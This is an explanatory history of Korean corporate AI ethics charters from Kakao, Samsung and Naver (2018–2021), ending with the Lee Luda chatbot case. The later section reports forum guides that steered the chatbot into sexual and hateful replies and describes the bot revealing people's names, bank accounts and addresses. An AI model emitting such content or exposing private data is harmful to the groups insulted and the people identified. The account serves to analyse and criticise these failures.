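# Korean corporate AI ethics charters, from Kakao to Naver, 2018 to 2021

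## Why did Korean companies start writing AI ethics charters?

An AI ethics charter is a company's public statement of the principles it intends to follow when it develops and uses artificial intelligence. Companies write these charters voluntarily, and no law penalizes them for breaking one. Three of South Korea's largest technology companies published one between 2018 and 2021. Kakao announced its Algorithm Ethics Charter on 31 January 2018, Samsung Electronics published its AI Ethics Principles in 2019, and Naver published its own AI Ethics Principles in February 2021. *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024), the main scholarly history of Korean AI policy, describes Kakao's charter as the first formal policy of its kind in Korean industry. Lim also directed the Seoul National University group that helped Naver write its principles, so the paper is not a fully independent account.

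Kakao runs KakaoTalk, Korea's main messaging app, Naver runs the country's largest web portal, and Samsung Electronics makes devices. *Through the Looking Glass* (Dwyer and Hutchinson, 2019), a study of Korean news portals, reports that 93% of Korean smartphone owners used KakaoTalk. Kakao also gained Daum, then the second-largest portal, in a 2014 merger. Naver's portal offers search, news, shopping, blogs, mail and cartoons. The two portals had unusual influence in public life. *South Korea* (Kim, 2017), a country report for the Reuters Institute, found that Naver (64%) and Daum (36%) were the most popular news outlets in Korea, ahead of the newspapers' and broadcasters' own sites.

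Binding law already covered some of the issues in the charters. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) enforces the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), Korea's general data protection law, and can fine companies. Korea had no general AI law when the three companies published their charters; the AI Basic Act came later.

### A robot charter and a game of Go

In 2007, a decade before any company wrote a charter for intelligent machines, Korean government officials drafted a Robot Ethics Charter under a forthcoming law to promote the robot industry. They hoped that an agreed ethical foundation would help the industry grow, but the government never adopted the draft. Some scholars revived it in 2018, when the law was close to expiring, but the law was extended by ten years and the charter remained a draft. Park and colleagues suggest that the charter was neglected because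 most Korean robots work in factories, where the public never encounters them. Even in 2022, industrial robot sales were about 2,975 billion won, three times the figure for service robots.

AI drew public attention in Korea in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go. The board game is popular in Korea, and Lee had dominated it for over a decade. A computer had mastered chess in 1997, but Go allows far more possible moves, and most observers thought the best human players could still beat computers at it. Park and colleagues say Koreans reacted with shock, then fascination, and were on the whole favourable to the technology. They call the match one of the most significant triggers of the country's debate on governing AI. They cite a government policy briefing but no opinion polls, so their account of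 the public mood is largely their own judgement.

In December 2016 a group of ministries issued a master plan for an "intelligent information society" that listed an ethical and legal framework among its main tasks. A presidential committee on the "fourth industrial revolution" followed in 2017 to carry out the plan. Officials still put growth first. They built their industrial policy around data, networks and AI, and worried more that early regulation would stifle new products than that the products would do harm.

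### What the state wrote between 2018 and 2020

The first official ethics principles came out of that master plan. In 2018 the Ministry of Science and ICT, with a public agency and an expert forum, released guidelines built on four words that spell PACT:

- publicness, meaning that the benefits of the technology should reach everyone;
- accountability, meaning a clear division of responsibility for its effects;
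- controllability, meaning that people can manage the technology safely and stop it when they must;
- transparency, meaning openness about systems that outsiders cannot easily judge.

The guidelines divide duties among developers, providers and users. A draft that Korea's anti-corruption commission printed in a business-ethics briefing in January 2019 contained some concrete duties. Developers were to keep socially discriminatory elements out of their designs and not to build techniques of concealment. Providers were to decide in advance how they would compensate people after an accident. Users also had duties, such as learning the instructions for the products they used.

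The Korea Communications Commission, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, issued a second set of principles on 11 November 2019. On 17 December, the cabinet of President Moon Jae-in adopted a national AI strategy whose headline figures were economic. *‘인공지능(AI) 윤리 가이드라인’의 중요성과 국가별 대응 현황* (roughly, "The importance of AI ethics guidelines and how countries are responding"), an overview by Korea's Center for Research Ethics Information, reports that the government expected AI to add up to 455 trillion won to the economy by 2030. The strategy also called for ethical standards in line with those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, by the end of 2020, and an ethics curriculum from 2021. Park and colleagues regard it as the first government initiative aimed specifically at AI's effects on society, although it left open what the standards would contain.

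An expert group compared principles from Korea and abroad, wrote a draft and gathered opinions for a year. On 23 December 2020 the presidential committee announced the resulting Human-centered Artificial Intelligence Ethical Standards (here, the 2020 national standards). They consist of three basic principles and ten requirements, apply from development to use, and have no legal force.

Park and colleagues find the principles in the Korean government's AI ethics standards conventional, close to what governments and companies elsewhere had already published. The statement of purpose is more unusual because it makes self-regulation a goal, while many governments have tolerated it in AI for want of anything better. Under self-regulation, a company or an industry sets and enforces its own rules, without legal penalty. In Park and colleagues' translation, the government aimed at "creating a self-regulatory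 environment in the industrial and economic sectors". It also wanted to avoid constraining research and industrial growth, and wrote of "refraining from imposing unfair burdens on companies pursuing legitimate profits".

The reasoning behind that goal is commercial as much as moral. The OECD's entry on the standards, *HUMAN-CENTERED NATIONAL GUIDELINES FOR AI ETHICS*, lists biased data, algorithmic discrimination and privacy breaches as risks, then explains that ethics will help a growing industry by securing the public's trust. On this view, a scandal mainly threatens adoption, so companies have their own reasons to prevent one. The entry, last updated in September 2022, records that nobody had evaluated the policy.

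### Steering without a law

The state can have considerable influence on a company's charter even when the charter is voluntary. Park and colleagues write that Korean officials, even when they encouraged self-regulation, often nudged industry towards their policy goals through administrative guidance, direct talks and incentives. These three methods work differently, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

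Ministry guidance carries no penalty, but it shows a company's lawyers what officials regard as proper conduct, and it may later become law. The content of PACT, for example, is now in Article 62(1) of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatisation, which came into force in December 2020. A company that had already written similar rules for itself would have had less to change.

The communications regulator's principles of November 2019 are a good example of direct talks. The regulator consulted experts and companies on the text until October of that year. The Center for Research Ethics Information names thirteen of the participants, including Kakao, Samsung Electronics, the three Korean mobile carriers and the local arms of Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Naver is not on the list, but the list is not exhaustive. Such talks let companies and regulators influence each other. Under the finished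 principles, a company should inform users about systems that seriously affect them, but only so far as this does not infringe its legitimate interests. Kakao had made much the same reservation in its own charter almost two years earlier, to protect its competitiveness. The Korean AI industry association made a similar exception for trade secrets in a declaration that 72 member companies joined in 2019. There is no evidence that Kakao asked the regulator for the clause, though it would have been easy to agree on.

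There is less evidence that government incentives led companies to write charters. The science ministry, which led the work on AI ethics, also paid for much of what the AI industry needed. In September 2020 it launched a "data dam" programme of seven projects, including training data, cloud services and vouchers for AI products, after choosing the main companies to carry them out. Companies hoping for such contracts had reason to stay on good terms with the ministry. But there is no sign that the ministry's choices depended on a company's ethics policy.

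The early Korean charters, including Kakao's and Samsung's, were probably not attempts to head off stricter rules from parliament, a common reason for industries to regulate themselves. Members of the National Assembly introduced six bills on AI, robotics and related technologies between February 2017 and November 2019, but these bills leaned towards promoting the technology, and all of them lapsed in May 2020.

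Pressure did not come from abroad either. Korea chaired the group of more than fifty experts that drafted the OECD's AI principles of May 2019, but those principles were voluntary, like most international texts of the time. Park and colleagues conclude that the principles gave Korea little reason to change course, and that the talks even let Korean officials voice doubts about strict rules made in advance.

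### The companies' own reasons

Kakao's charter was part of a worldwide wave of AI principles. In the anti-corruption commission's briefing, the consultant Han Sang-ki, 한 (2019), in *인공지능 윤리의 주요 이슈와 기업의 대응* ("Key issues in AI ethics and how companies respond"), describes many institutions and research bodies issuing ethical codes and guidelines for AI. Han considers the most representative example to be the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers declared in California in January 2017. Microsoft and DeepMind had also published principles and told their engineers to follow them. Han based his advice to Korean managers on other companies' failures. Google's image recognition had labelled a Black woman a gorilla, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay had picked up racist language while in use. Han argued that companies needed principles and a strict internal process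 to enforce them, because otherwise they could unexpectedly face a damaged reputation, a lawsuit or a legal sanction.

Elsewhere in the same briefing, the commission explains Kakao's charter in similar terms. It accepts that Kakao acted out of social responsibility, but also calls the charter a rational business decision. It argues that AI in 2018 mostly recommended products, but that customers would soon want an assistant whose answers they could rely on, and would not buy one that answered worse than a person. A company that shipped a faulty system without noticing would also face large legal and financial risks. This is an outside interpretation from a body that wanted other companies to follow Kakao's example. Kakao itself has drawn attention to being early. It has described its charter as the first by a Korean company, and in November 2018 it spoke on corporate AI ethics at a UNESCO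 forum.

In a later press release about its news service, Kakao (2023) gave another reason, listing the charter among its responses to "social demands for algorithm transparency". This is plausible for the owner of a large news portal, and it would explain why Kakao referred to algorithms in the 2018 title, while the other two companies referred to AI. But the release is weak evidence of what Kakao was thinking at the time, because it came five years later and lists the charter among the steps taken "last year", although Kakao elsewhere dates the charter to January 2018.

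The international connection is closer for Samsung. In 2018 it became the first Korean company to join the Partnership on AI, a consortium in which companies discuss the social effects of AI. Samsung planned to take part in several areas, including "Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI", and the principles it announced in 2019 focused on the same three values. Because Samsung sells devices worldwide, it could well have written these principles without prompting from the Korean government.

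Kakao published its charter before the 2019 strategy and the 2020 national standards existed, and everyone involved was borrowing from the same international principles. This complicates the claim that the state shaped the charters. Park and colleagues see similarities between the companies' rules and the government's guidance as a sign of official influence. Hwang and Park, in *The Threat of AI and Our Response*, compare seven Korean AI charters and read them as responses to common fears, which they group under machines making value judgements, malicious use and human alienation. Such shared fears can produce similar texts without anyone giving instructions. The state's demonstrable role was to make voluntary rules a respectable option and keep that option open.

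It most likely influenced Naver, which published its charter last. The research-ethics centre's overview, which seems to date from the autumn of 2020, credits Naver with privacy reviews of new services and regular privacy reports but mentions no AI charter. In November 2020 the Consumers Union of Korea published a bill of rights for the age of AI. One of its eight principles was relief for people harmed by the technology. The national standards followed in December. By the time Naver published its charter in February 2021, a start-up had also withdrawn its chatbot, Lee Luda, over hateful remarks and the use of private messages, so Koreans had a domestic scandal to consider when judging companies' promises.

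## What did Kakao, Samsung and Naver promise?

All three charters take only a few minutes to read. Kakao's original charter, from January 2018, is five sentences long. Samsung announced three principles in 2019 and gave them one line in its annual sustainability report. Naver's charter, from February 2021, is longer, with a preamble and five principles, each followed by a paragraph of explanation. Because the texts are so short, a single word can change what a company has promised, and some of the important words differ between the Korean and English versions.

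### Kakao's five sentences

The anti-corruption commission printed Kakao's charter in full in January 2019, in the briefing to which 한 (Han Sang-ki) contributed. The Center for Research Ethics Information later printed the same five clauses. In translation, Kakao undertook to:

- keep all its work on algorithms within the ethics of society, and so pursue the benefit and happiness of humankind;
- be on guard against intentional social discrimination in the results of algorithms;
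- collect, analyse and use training data, the examples from which an algorithm learns, on the basis of social ethics;
- manage algorithms strictly so that nobody can arbitrarily damage or influence them;
- explain algorithms sincerely, for the sake of users' trust, as far as this does not harm its competitiveness.

According to the commission's briefing, Kakao built the charter around four worries: that developers might deliberately design an algorithm to discriminate, that private records might end up in training data, that an algorithm written with malicious intent might escape control, and that secrecy might make unfair results hard to notice and correct. The clauses fit these worries only loosely. Privacy was one of the reasons for the clause on training data, but Kakao did not use the word there and referred instead to "social ethics", which it did not define. PIPA already governed personal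 data, and "social ethics" could in principle require more than the law does, but an outsider would have struggled to tell when Kakao had broken the clause.

The word "intentional" (의도적인) considerably narrows Kakao's promise on discrimination, because few developers set out to disadvantage anyone. The same briefing gives a more typical example of discrimination. Amazon scrapped a recruitment program that marked down graduates of women's colleges, although its developers had expected it to be fairer than human recruiters. The commission also explains that data on women, disabled people and people of colour is harder to collect, so an algorithm can learn a bias from the gaps. Taken literally, Kakao's clause would not apply to either case.

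Kakao's *AI Ethics*, a later English version of the charter, includes a promise to "ensure that algorithms shall not generate biased results". This promise covers outcomes regardless of intent, and is probably stronger than any company could keep. Kakao may have changed its policy in the meantime or translated loosely. Loose translation is a little more likely, because the other original clauses are much the same in both languages. Either way, the English list includes a clause that Kakao added only in 2022, so the Korean text is the better guide to what Kakao promised in 2018.

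The English version also says that nobody may manipulate an algorithm "internally or externally". This is a serious commitment for the owner of a large news portal, since both its own staff and outsiders could gain from moving a story up or down. Kakao's sentence is about people tampering with algorithms, a much more ordinary danger than the one the commission connects with the charter, a malicious algorithm running out of control. The commission admits that this fear is a staple of science fiction.

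The last clause, on explanation, lets Kakao judge what would harm its competitiveness. Some such limit is defensible, because if Kakao published exactly how it ranks news or search results, rivals could copy the method and publishers could game it. But Kakao could also use the clause to withhold the facts a critic would most want to see, and it did not offer a compromise, such as showing the details to an independent reviewer.

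### What Kakao added by 2021

Kakao says it added a clause on inclusion in 2019 and one on children and young people in 2020, both before Naver published its charter. In the English version, the inclusion clause commits Kakao to ensuring that its algorithm-based technology and services "embrace our society", which probably wouldn't rule out any product. The clause on children is more practical, because a product team could turn it into a check before launch. It commits Kakao to giving priority to protecting children and young people from inappropriate information and threats, starting when it develops the algorithm and designs the service.

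Kakao's privacy advisory committee added a privacy clause to the company's AI ethics charter in 2022, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Launches 3rd Privacy Advisory Committee and Revises Algorithm Ethics Charter*. Kakao, which ran Korea's main messaging app, therefore had no explicit promise about privacy in its charter at the end of 2021.

The commission describes the charter as a written statement of what developers must observe when they design an algorithm. Kakao set no penalty for ignoring it, named nobody to review products against it and gave users no way to complain under it. Han's advice in the same briefing went further, telling companies to have a committee of varied experts look for ethical problems before a launch, to test training data for social bias, and to open a channel for users to report problems, with a policy for responding. Kakao's plans at the time were fairly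 modest, such as letting people control air purifiers, heating and lifts through KakaoTalk messages. The commission expected the charter to attract more attention once companies used AI in areas such as hiring.

### Samsung's three words

Samsung presented its principles at CES 2019, a consumer electronics fair. Its sustainability report lists them as fairness, accountability and transparency but defines none of them (Samsung, 2019). The company says these principles will dictate "every decision" from a product's development to its release, and it promises internal guidelines and training for employees. Without definitions, a reader cannot tell which decisions the commitment would change.

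The same page of the report also lists Samsung's aims for its AI products, which are easy to confuse with its three ethical principles. Samsung wanted the products to be "User Centric", "Always Learning", "Always There", "Always Helpful" and "Always Safe". It did not include safety among its ethical principles.

Samsung did more on safety through the Partnership on AI. It joined on 9 November 2018, two months before CES, according to Samsung's *AI for Good*, a list of its announcements. It planned to take part in the consortium's work on fairness, transparency, safety-critical AI and AI's effects on society. The Center for Research Ethics Information gives examples of the questions involved, such as how to make ethical decisions in medicine and how to prevent disputes when automation removes jobs. By the time of the 2019 report, Samsung was participating in working groups on safer AI and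 best practice. The report does not mention any power for the consortium to check Samsung's products.

A fuller statement exists, but its date is uncertain. On an undated web page, Samsung's *AI Ethics*, the company sets out three short commitments under each principle:

- **Fairness:** Samsung will apply equality and diversity throughout an AI system's life, will not encourage or spread negative or unfair bias, and will try to make access easy for all users.
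- **Transparency:** users will know that they are dealing with AI, Samsung will make its decisions explainable as far as technology allows, and it will be open about how it collects and uses personal data.
- **Accountability:** Samsung will apply social and ethical responsibility to AI, protect systems against data breaches and cyberattacks, and work to benefit society.

This page is probably later than the sustainability report. In the report Samsung promises guidelines for employees, while on the web page it has already set them up. One of the product aims has also changed, from "Always Learning" to "Always Getting Better". An undated Samsung newsroom text still has the older aim, and it lists the principles only as "With Fairness, With Accountability and With Transparency". Samsung can therefore be shown to have promised only those three principles, guidelines for employees, and training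 in 2019. The nine commitments may have followed soon afterwards, but they are not reliable evidence of the original announcement.

Samsung's current policy is even weaker evidence of what the company promised in 2019. Its *AI Ethics Principles*, an eight-page document that mentions compulsory staff training since 2024, lists grounds on which the company will try to avoid discrimination, including gender, ethnicity, nationality, income and sexual orientation. Neither the 2019 report nor the short web page has such a list.

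### How Naver wrote its principles

Naver worked on its charter with the Seoul National University AI Policy Initiative (SAPI), a research group directed by Yong Lim. Naver and SAPI described the process in the *NAVER-SAPI AI Report* of November 2021. Lim says in the foreword that the two sides tried to be as detailed as possible about the drafting, "perhaps even overdoing so". The report describes the process much more fully than the Kakao and Samsung documents above, but its account comes entirely from the people who did the work.

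The collaboration began in 2018. At first Naver's staff mostly listened at SAPI's annual conference and its seminars on AI's effects on growth, employment and ethics. The company says these discussions persuaded it to explain its view of AI to the public. It wanted principles that its teams could keep applying and that would meet society's expectations without holding back innovation.

In early February 2020 SAPI gave Naver reference material based on principles from around the world. It advised Naver to start from the company's most important values and to consult people inside and outside the company, because the public would not trust the result otherwise. Agenda Research, Naver's department for industry and policy research, then compiled a paper on the company's philosophy and existing AI products, and reviewed it with SAPI. That paper became the basis of the charter, which helps explain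 why the finished text has so much about "connectivity" and "daily tools", terms Naver uses in its corporate presentations.

Naver's technology leaders reviewed a draft in November 2020 and discussed it several times. In one example Naver gives, a clause was titled "Designing a reliable and safe service", where "reliable" (신뢰할 수 있고) referred to the stability of an AI model, as in many foreign principles. Some participants pointed out that Koreans could also understand the word as "trustworthy". Trustworthiness is usually the overall aim of AI ethics, so it seemed odd to make it half of one clause. After talking to SAPI, Naver changed the title to "Accounting for safety in service design".

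Naver had a sensible reason for removing the ambiguous word, but did not replace it with a clearer one, such as "stable" or "accurate". As a result, the final charter has no principle on how dependably an AI system should work. Naver acknowledges that AI is "not infallible" and promises to keep improving it, which is a weaker commitment.

SAPI and Naver revised the text again at the end of 2020 and planned its release. On 3 February 2021 they held an online meeting to hear from staff. The English version of the report calls this a "company-wide meeting", but in the Korean version Naver explains that a month earlier it had asked all its executive leaders to recommend people from their departments who could give an expert opinion on the principles. The participants came from many departments and occupations, but their managers had chosen them. Naver does not mention any changes resulting from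 the meeting. It published the principles on 17 February in a public webinar with SAPI.

The text was final by then, so the webinar announced it rather than opening it to consultation. SAPI had advised Naver to listen to people outside the company, and Naver says it consulted outside experts throughout, but it names no consumer groups or users among those who commented on the draft. The final text does not explain how someone could challenge a decision, which a consumer group might have asked about.

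The dates also limit how much other events could have influenced the wording. Naver had a full draft a month before the government announced the 2020 national standards, and SAPI's reference material predated the standards by ten months. The long consultation on the standards may still have influenced the draft, and officials may have encouraged Naver to publish it. The trade newspaper ETNews, reporting on the webinar, said Naver had been discussing AI ethics before the Lee Luda chatbot's troubles began, so the charter did not begin as a response to them.

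### What Naver's principles require

The preamble to NAVER (2021) commits "every one of us at NAVER" to respecting the principles when developing and using AI. ETNews reported that the principles apply to planning and marketing staff who use AI as well as to developers. The commission's description of Kakao's charter is narrower and mentions only developers. Naver's preamble does not cover other companies that might build products on its AI.

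The opening principle puts human-centred values first and describes AI as a daily tool for people, but it would rarely settle a practical question. In the principle on diversity, Naver says it will try to keep its AI from discriminating unjustly against its users or anyone else. Unlike Kakao's Korean clause, this one does not depend on intent, and it also protects non-users whom Naver's systems may affect. In Korean, Naver says it *will* develop and use AI in this way, which is slightly firmer than the English "will endeavor". The difference may be a matter of style, because Naver says it took SAPI's advice on the English text and looked for natural and academically accurate phrasing instead of translating word for word.

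In both languages, the word "unjustly" allows differences in treatment that have a reasonable basis, which a shopping service could hardly work without. The charter does not specify who decides what is reasonable. Naver's reasons for including diversity are also partly commercial. It says that nobody would need a search engine if only one product or piece of information existed, and that it wants many distinctive creators and businesses to connect with users. Having a variety of sellers is different from treating men and women equally, and a company could do one without the other.

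Naver accepts a duty to give users a reasonable explanation of the AI they encounter in daily life, in terms they can understand, on request or when necessary. It presents this as its way of achieving transparency, but worries that excessive or difficult explanations would make a service less convenient. The concern has some merit, since few people want a long explanation before each search result. Explaining on request would avoid this problem, but Naver also says that the method and level of explanation can vary with the context, so a user who asks may still get very little.

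All three companies limited their promises to explain. Kakao's promise is limited by its competitiveness, Naver's by convenience and context, and Samsung's, on its undated page, by what technology can do. Samsung's limit is the easiest to defend, because it excludes only explanations that nobody could give. Kakao's suits the company best, since it allows Kakao to withhold an explanation that it could give.

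In the headline of its safety principle, Naver promises to design services "that do not cause harm to people at any stage". The explanation below is narrower. It specifies threats to life and physical harm, which Naver confirms in the joint report are its standard of safety. Naver will consider these risks in design and testing and after release. This standard suits a company developing robots and self-driving cars, but it is less useful to someone whom a chatbot insults or humiliates. That gap is surprising in a charter that appeared only weeks after Lee Luda was withdrawn. Such a person would have to rely on the diversity principle, which would apply only if the remark was discriminatory.

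Naver promised more on privacy than on any other subject. It says it will try to protect users' privacy beyond its legal duties, and to build data security into AI services from the development stage, an approach called "privacy by design". The wording follows the principles of its existing privacy centre. PIPA already sets the legal minimum, so a promise to exceed it could give users meaningful extra protection. But Naver does not say by how much or in what respect. For example, it gives no limit on how long it keeps data, and no rule on whether it may train AI on private messages.

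Naver seems to have known that the text alone would achieve little. In the joint report, it reasons that if it could not point to real cases, the principles were probably too abstract to use. It planned to collect and publish such cases, report on its progress, and share its experience with start-ups, which could not easily afford outside experts. It also planned a channel for employees' questions, with help from SAPI when needed. The Korean version describes this channel as a kind of mailing group, and it was not meant for users with complaints. These were all still plans in November 2021, nine months after Naver published the principles.

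### The three charters compared

The table shows what the companies had promised as of the end of 2021. It lists Samsung's 2019 announcement separately from the undated web page, which may be later.

| | Kakao (2018, with additions of 2019 and 2020) | Samsung (2019) | Naver (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discrimination** | Guards against intentional social discrimination | "Fairness", undefined. Undated page: no encouraging or spreading unfair bias | No unjust discrimination against anyone, including non-users |
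| **Data and privacy** | Training data subject to "social ethics"; no privacy clause | Nothing specific in the principles. Undated page: openness about personal data, protection against breaches | Efforts to go beyond the law; data security from the development stage |
| **Explanation** | Sincere, unless it harms competitiveness | "Transparency", undefined. Undated page: as far as technology allows | Reasonable, on request or when necessary; level depends on context |
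| **Safety** | No general clause; priority for protecting children and young people | A product aim, not one of the three ethical principles | No threat to life or physical harm |
| **Who must follow it** | Kakao; the commission mentions developers | Samsung, with guidelines and training for employees | Everyone at Naver |
| **Enforcement or complaint** | None | No penalty or complaints route | No penalty or complaints route; a planned channel for staff questions |

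## What went wrong with the Lee Luda chatbot?

Lee Luda, also written Iruda, was a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. It made hateful remarks about minorities, and its maker, Scatter Lab, had built it from private messages without valid consent. Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up that was not one of the three companies with charters, launched the bot on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 and suspended it on 11 January 2021, five weeks before Naver published its principles. The privacy regulator later penalised the company for using the messages, but not for the remarks.

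### Nineteen days on Messenger

Scatter Lab began in 2011 and made apps that analysed people's conversations. Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* describes how one of them, Science of Love, worked. A user downloaded a chat from KakaoTalk, uploaded it to the app and paid about $4.50 for a report on whether the other person had romantic feelings. The app looked at signs such as how quickly the other person replied and who usually wrote first. The messages therefore came from Kakao's users, not from Kakao itself. But the other person in each chat had no way of knowing what happened to it.

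The apps gave Scatter Lab a huge stock of casual Korean conversation. Investors including the games company NCSOFT and SoftBank Ventures had put more than 6.4 billion won into the business. Lee Luda was meant to be everyone's first AI friend. The head of product said the team chose a female character because most of its developers were women and the target users were teenage girls and women in their twenties and thirties. Oh finds this explanation too simple and notes that the chief executive, the co-founders and most of the engineers were men.

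The bot was immediately popular. Daum News' *Foul-mouthed chatbot Luda brings belated lesson in AI ethics* (2021) reported more than 400,000 users on 12 January, and Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) later reported more than 750,000 within three weeks of the launch. According to Scatter Lab, about 85% of the users were teenagers.

On 30 December, a week after the launch, someone posted on Arca.live, a forum with mostly male users, about sexualising Lee Luda. Others shared guides to making the bot respond to sexual commands, with screenshots of the results. Scatter Lab issued a defensive statement on 8 January and kept the service running. By then users were also finding hateful replies. According to DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* (2021), the bot answered the word "lesbian" with "I really hate them. They look disgusting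 and it's creepy." The AI Incident Database's *Scatter Lab* page lists screenshots of similar replies about Black people and people with disabilities, and Oh also reports such replies about pregnant women.

Scatter Lab suspended the bot on 11 January, only after the company was also accused of misusing private chats. Earlier that day, a company official told reporters that its statement was late because outside lawyers were reviewing it (Hwang, *'AI Iruda' Developer, "Considering Temporary Service Suspension"... Statement Scheduled for This Afternoon*).

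Two days later, investigators from the PIPC and the Korea Internet & Security Agency visited the company's office. Cho's *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy* reports that Scatter Lab apologised that night, but maintained that its users' consent was legally sound and offered to delete data only for those who asked. Users wanted it to destroy all the KakaoTalk data, and some were preparing to sue. Choi's *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation* reports that four civic groups, including an association of progressive lawyers, urged the PIPC to investigate thoroughly and punish the company.

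On 15 January Scatter Lab went further and said it would discard Lee Luda's whole database and conversation model once the investigations were over. But it would still only delete the chats it had collected through its apps if asked to.

### How a retrieval chatbot answers

Most people now associate chatbots with programs that compose their answers word by word. Lee Luda was a retrieval chatbot, which answers by picking a stored sentence. It worked roughly as follows:

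1. Scatter Lab trained a language model on real KakaoTalk chats, so that the model learned what people tend to write after a given message.
2. It built a separate response database of about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties.
3. When a user wrote something, the system took that message, together with the earlier part of the conversation, as the context.
4. The model scored stored sentences by how well they would follow that context, and the bot sent one of them to the user.

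The model was a version of BERT, a type of language model that evaluates text and doesn't normally write it. *Fine-grained Post-training for Improving Retrieval-based Dialogue Systems* (Han, Hong and colleagues, 2021) explains that BERT learns how a possible response relates to a context of several utterances. Chats are better training material for this than formal prose. Slides from Hanyang University (2023) on Lee Luda's language model contrast an encyclopedia entry about a sixteenth-century admiral with a KakaoTalk exchange between two friends. One complains of hunger, and the other, also hungry, suggests going out to eat and then proposes tteokbokki, a dish of rice cakes. According to the slides, a model trained only on dialogue performed best. If a user told such a bot "I'm starving", a stored message suggesting tteokbokki would get a high score.

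Developers had a good reason to choose retrieval. 김 (2022), a Korean conference paper that names Lee Luda as an example of the method, points out that generative models' output is less stable and hard to manage. With retrieval, a company can in principle check every possible answer before launch. But nobody could read 100 million sentences, so Scatter Lab had to rely on automatic filters. Oh reports that, to suit the character, the company removed talk of military service and professional work, which would have sounded wrong coming from a woman student.

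This design also helps to explain the hateful replies. Oh says that Lee Luda did not learn from conversations after its release. Daum News reported that the system took in users' abusive conversations, as Microsoft's Tay had in 2016, but Oh's account is more convincing because the PIPC also found that the bot chose from a stock of existing messages. The forum guides for "training" the bot were probably instructions for steering it. Earlier messages formed part of the context, so a user could steer the conversation until an offensive stored sentence scored well.

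The woman who wrote a hateful remark may not have been writing about the group it was used to insult. The system could have taken "I really hate them" from a chat about insects and matched it to a question about lesbians. The effect on the reader was the same whether a reply came from prejudice in the data or a bad match. Scatter Lab never showed the public how much abuse its source chats contained, so nobody outside the company can tell how many replies had each cause.

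Scatter Lab had tried to block certain words and phrases, but said that such a filter could not prevent every inappropriate conversation. The reply about lesbians shows why, since a sentence can be hateful in context without containing a slur. The company's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, said that Lee Luda needed time to "properly socialize", and compared it to a child. Oh objects that this spreads the blame to everyone who talked to the bot. The comparison was also misleading because Lee Luda did not learn from its users, and would improve only if Scatter Lab changed the database, the filters or the scoring.

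### The assurance that nothing could leak

When Scatter Lab announced that it would discard the database, it also tried to reassure the people whose messages were in it. Koo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that the company said there was "absolutely no risk" of a leak because it had removed identifying details, the database consisted of separate, unlinked sentences, and the model stored what it had learned as vectors, or lists of numbers.

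The point about vectors partly holds for the model, which produced scores rather than sentences. It doesn't apply to the response database, which had to hold readable text because the bot sent that text to users. Splitting chats into single sentences doesn't solve the problem either. If a woman had once typed her address to her boyfriend, that one sentence would identify her, and the better the system was at matching replies to questions, the more likely it was to pick that sentence when a stranger asked Lee Luda where it lived.

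Everything therefore depended on how well Scatter Lab had removed the personal details, and there was already evidence that it had not done so properly. Oh reports that the bot gave users real names, bank accounts and addresses, including apartment numbers. Two days before the assurance, Scatter Lab had admitted that its automatic filter had missed some names in chat samples the company had published on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

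### The regulator's decision

The PIPC announced its decision on 28 April 2021, after about 100 days. It found eight violations of PIPA and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900), consisting of a 55.5 million won surcharge and 47.8 million won in fines. This was the first time the Korean government had penalised a company for the indiscriminate use of personal data in AI. Jo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* that even the experts disagreed about the case, and that the commission consulted industry, lawyers, academics and civic groups before it decided.

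The commission put the number of messages at about 9.4 billion, compared with the 10 billion the press had reported. They came from some 600,000 users of Science of Love and a second app, Text At. The commission found that Scatter Lab had trained the model on these messages without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them, which contradicts the company's account in January.

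The other breaches suggest that the company had been careless with data for some time. Scatter Lab had:

- collected the data of about 200,000 children under 14 without a parent's or guardian's consent, because it set no age limit;
- processed information about people's sex lives without asking for separate consent;
- kept the data of users who had closed their accounts;
- failed to delete or set apart the data of users who had been inactive for more than a year;
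- published 1,431 KakaoTalk messages on GitHub along with its AI models.

Scatter Lab collected data from about 120,000 children through Science of Love, 48,000 through Text At and 39,000 through Lee Luda itself, according to Yonhap. Most of the problem with children's data therefore lay in the older apps and would have existed even if Scatter Lab had never made a chatbot.

The GitHub messages, which Scatter Lab had put at roughly 1,700 sentences, were open to anyone between October 2019 and January 2021. They included 22 first names and 34 place names at the level of a district or neighbourhood, as well as people's gender and whether they were writing to a friend or a lover. A stranger might make little of this, but an acquaintance could well recognise a couple from it. PIPA forbids a company that gives pseudonymised data to others to include anything that could be used to identify a particular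 person. (Pseudonymised data is personal data altered so that it cannot identify someone without additional information.)

The violations all concerned personal data. The commission had no power under PIPA to penalize Scatter Lab for what Lee Luda said about lesbians or disabled people. Oh notes that Korea also lacks a comprehensive anti-discrimination law. Scatter Lab would have avoided this penalty if it had obtained proper consent and removed the personal details, even if the bot had made the same remarks.

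The penalty was also small, at about 172 won (15 US cents) for each of the 600,000 users and less than 2% of the money investors had put into the company.

### Why "new service development" was not consent

Scatter Lab's main defence was that its users had agreed to its use of their data. The privacy policies of Science of Love and Text At listed "new service development" as one purpose of data collection, and the company treated logging in as acceptance of those policies.

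The PIPC rejected this. In its view, logging in to a dating-advice app was not consent to a service like Lee Luda, and nobody could have foreseen such a use from the words "new service development". The clause also left users with less control over their own information and exposed them to harm they could not predict. Scatter Lab had therefore used the messages beyond the purpose for which it collected them. In a May 2021 case note, Park Kyuhong, a partner at the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, stresses another part of the PIPC's reasoning, that the new service could reveal users' conversations to other people, which is very different from using the same chats to improve the dating reports, for example.

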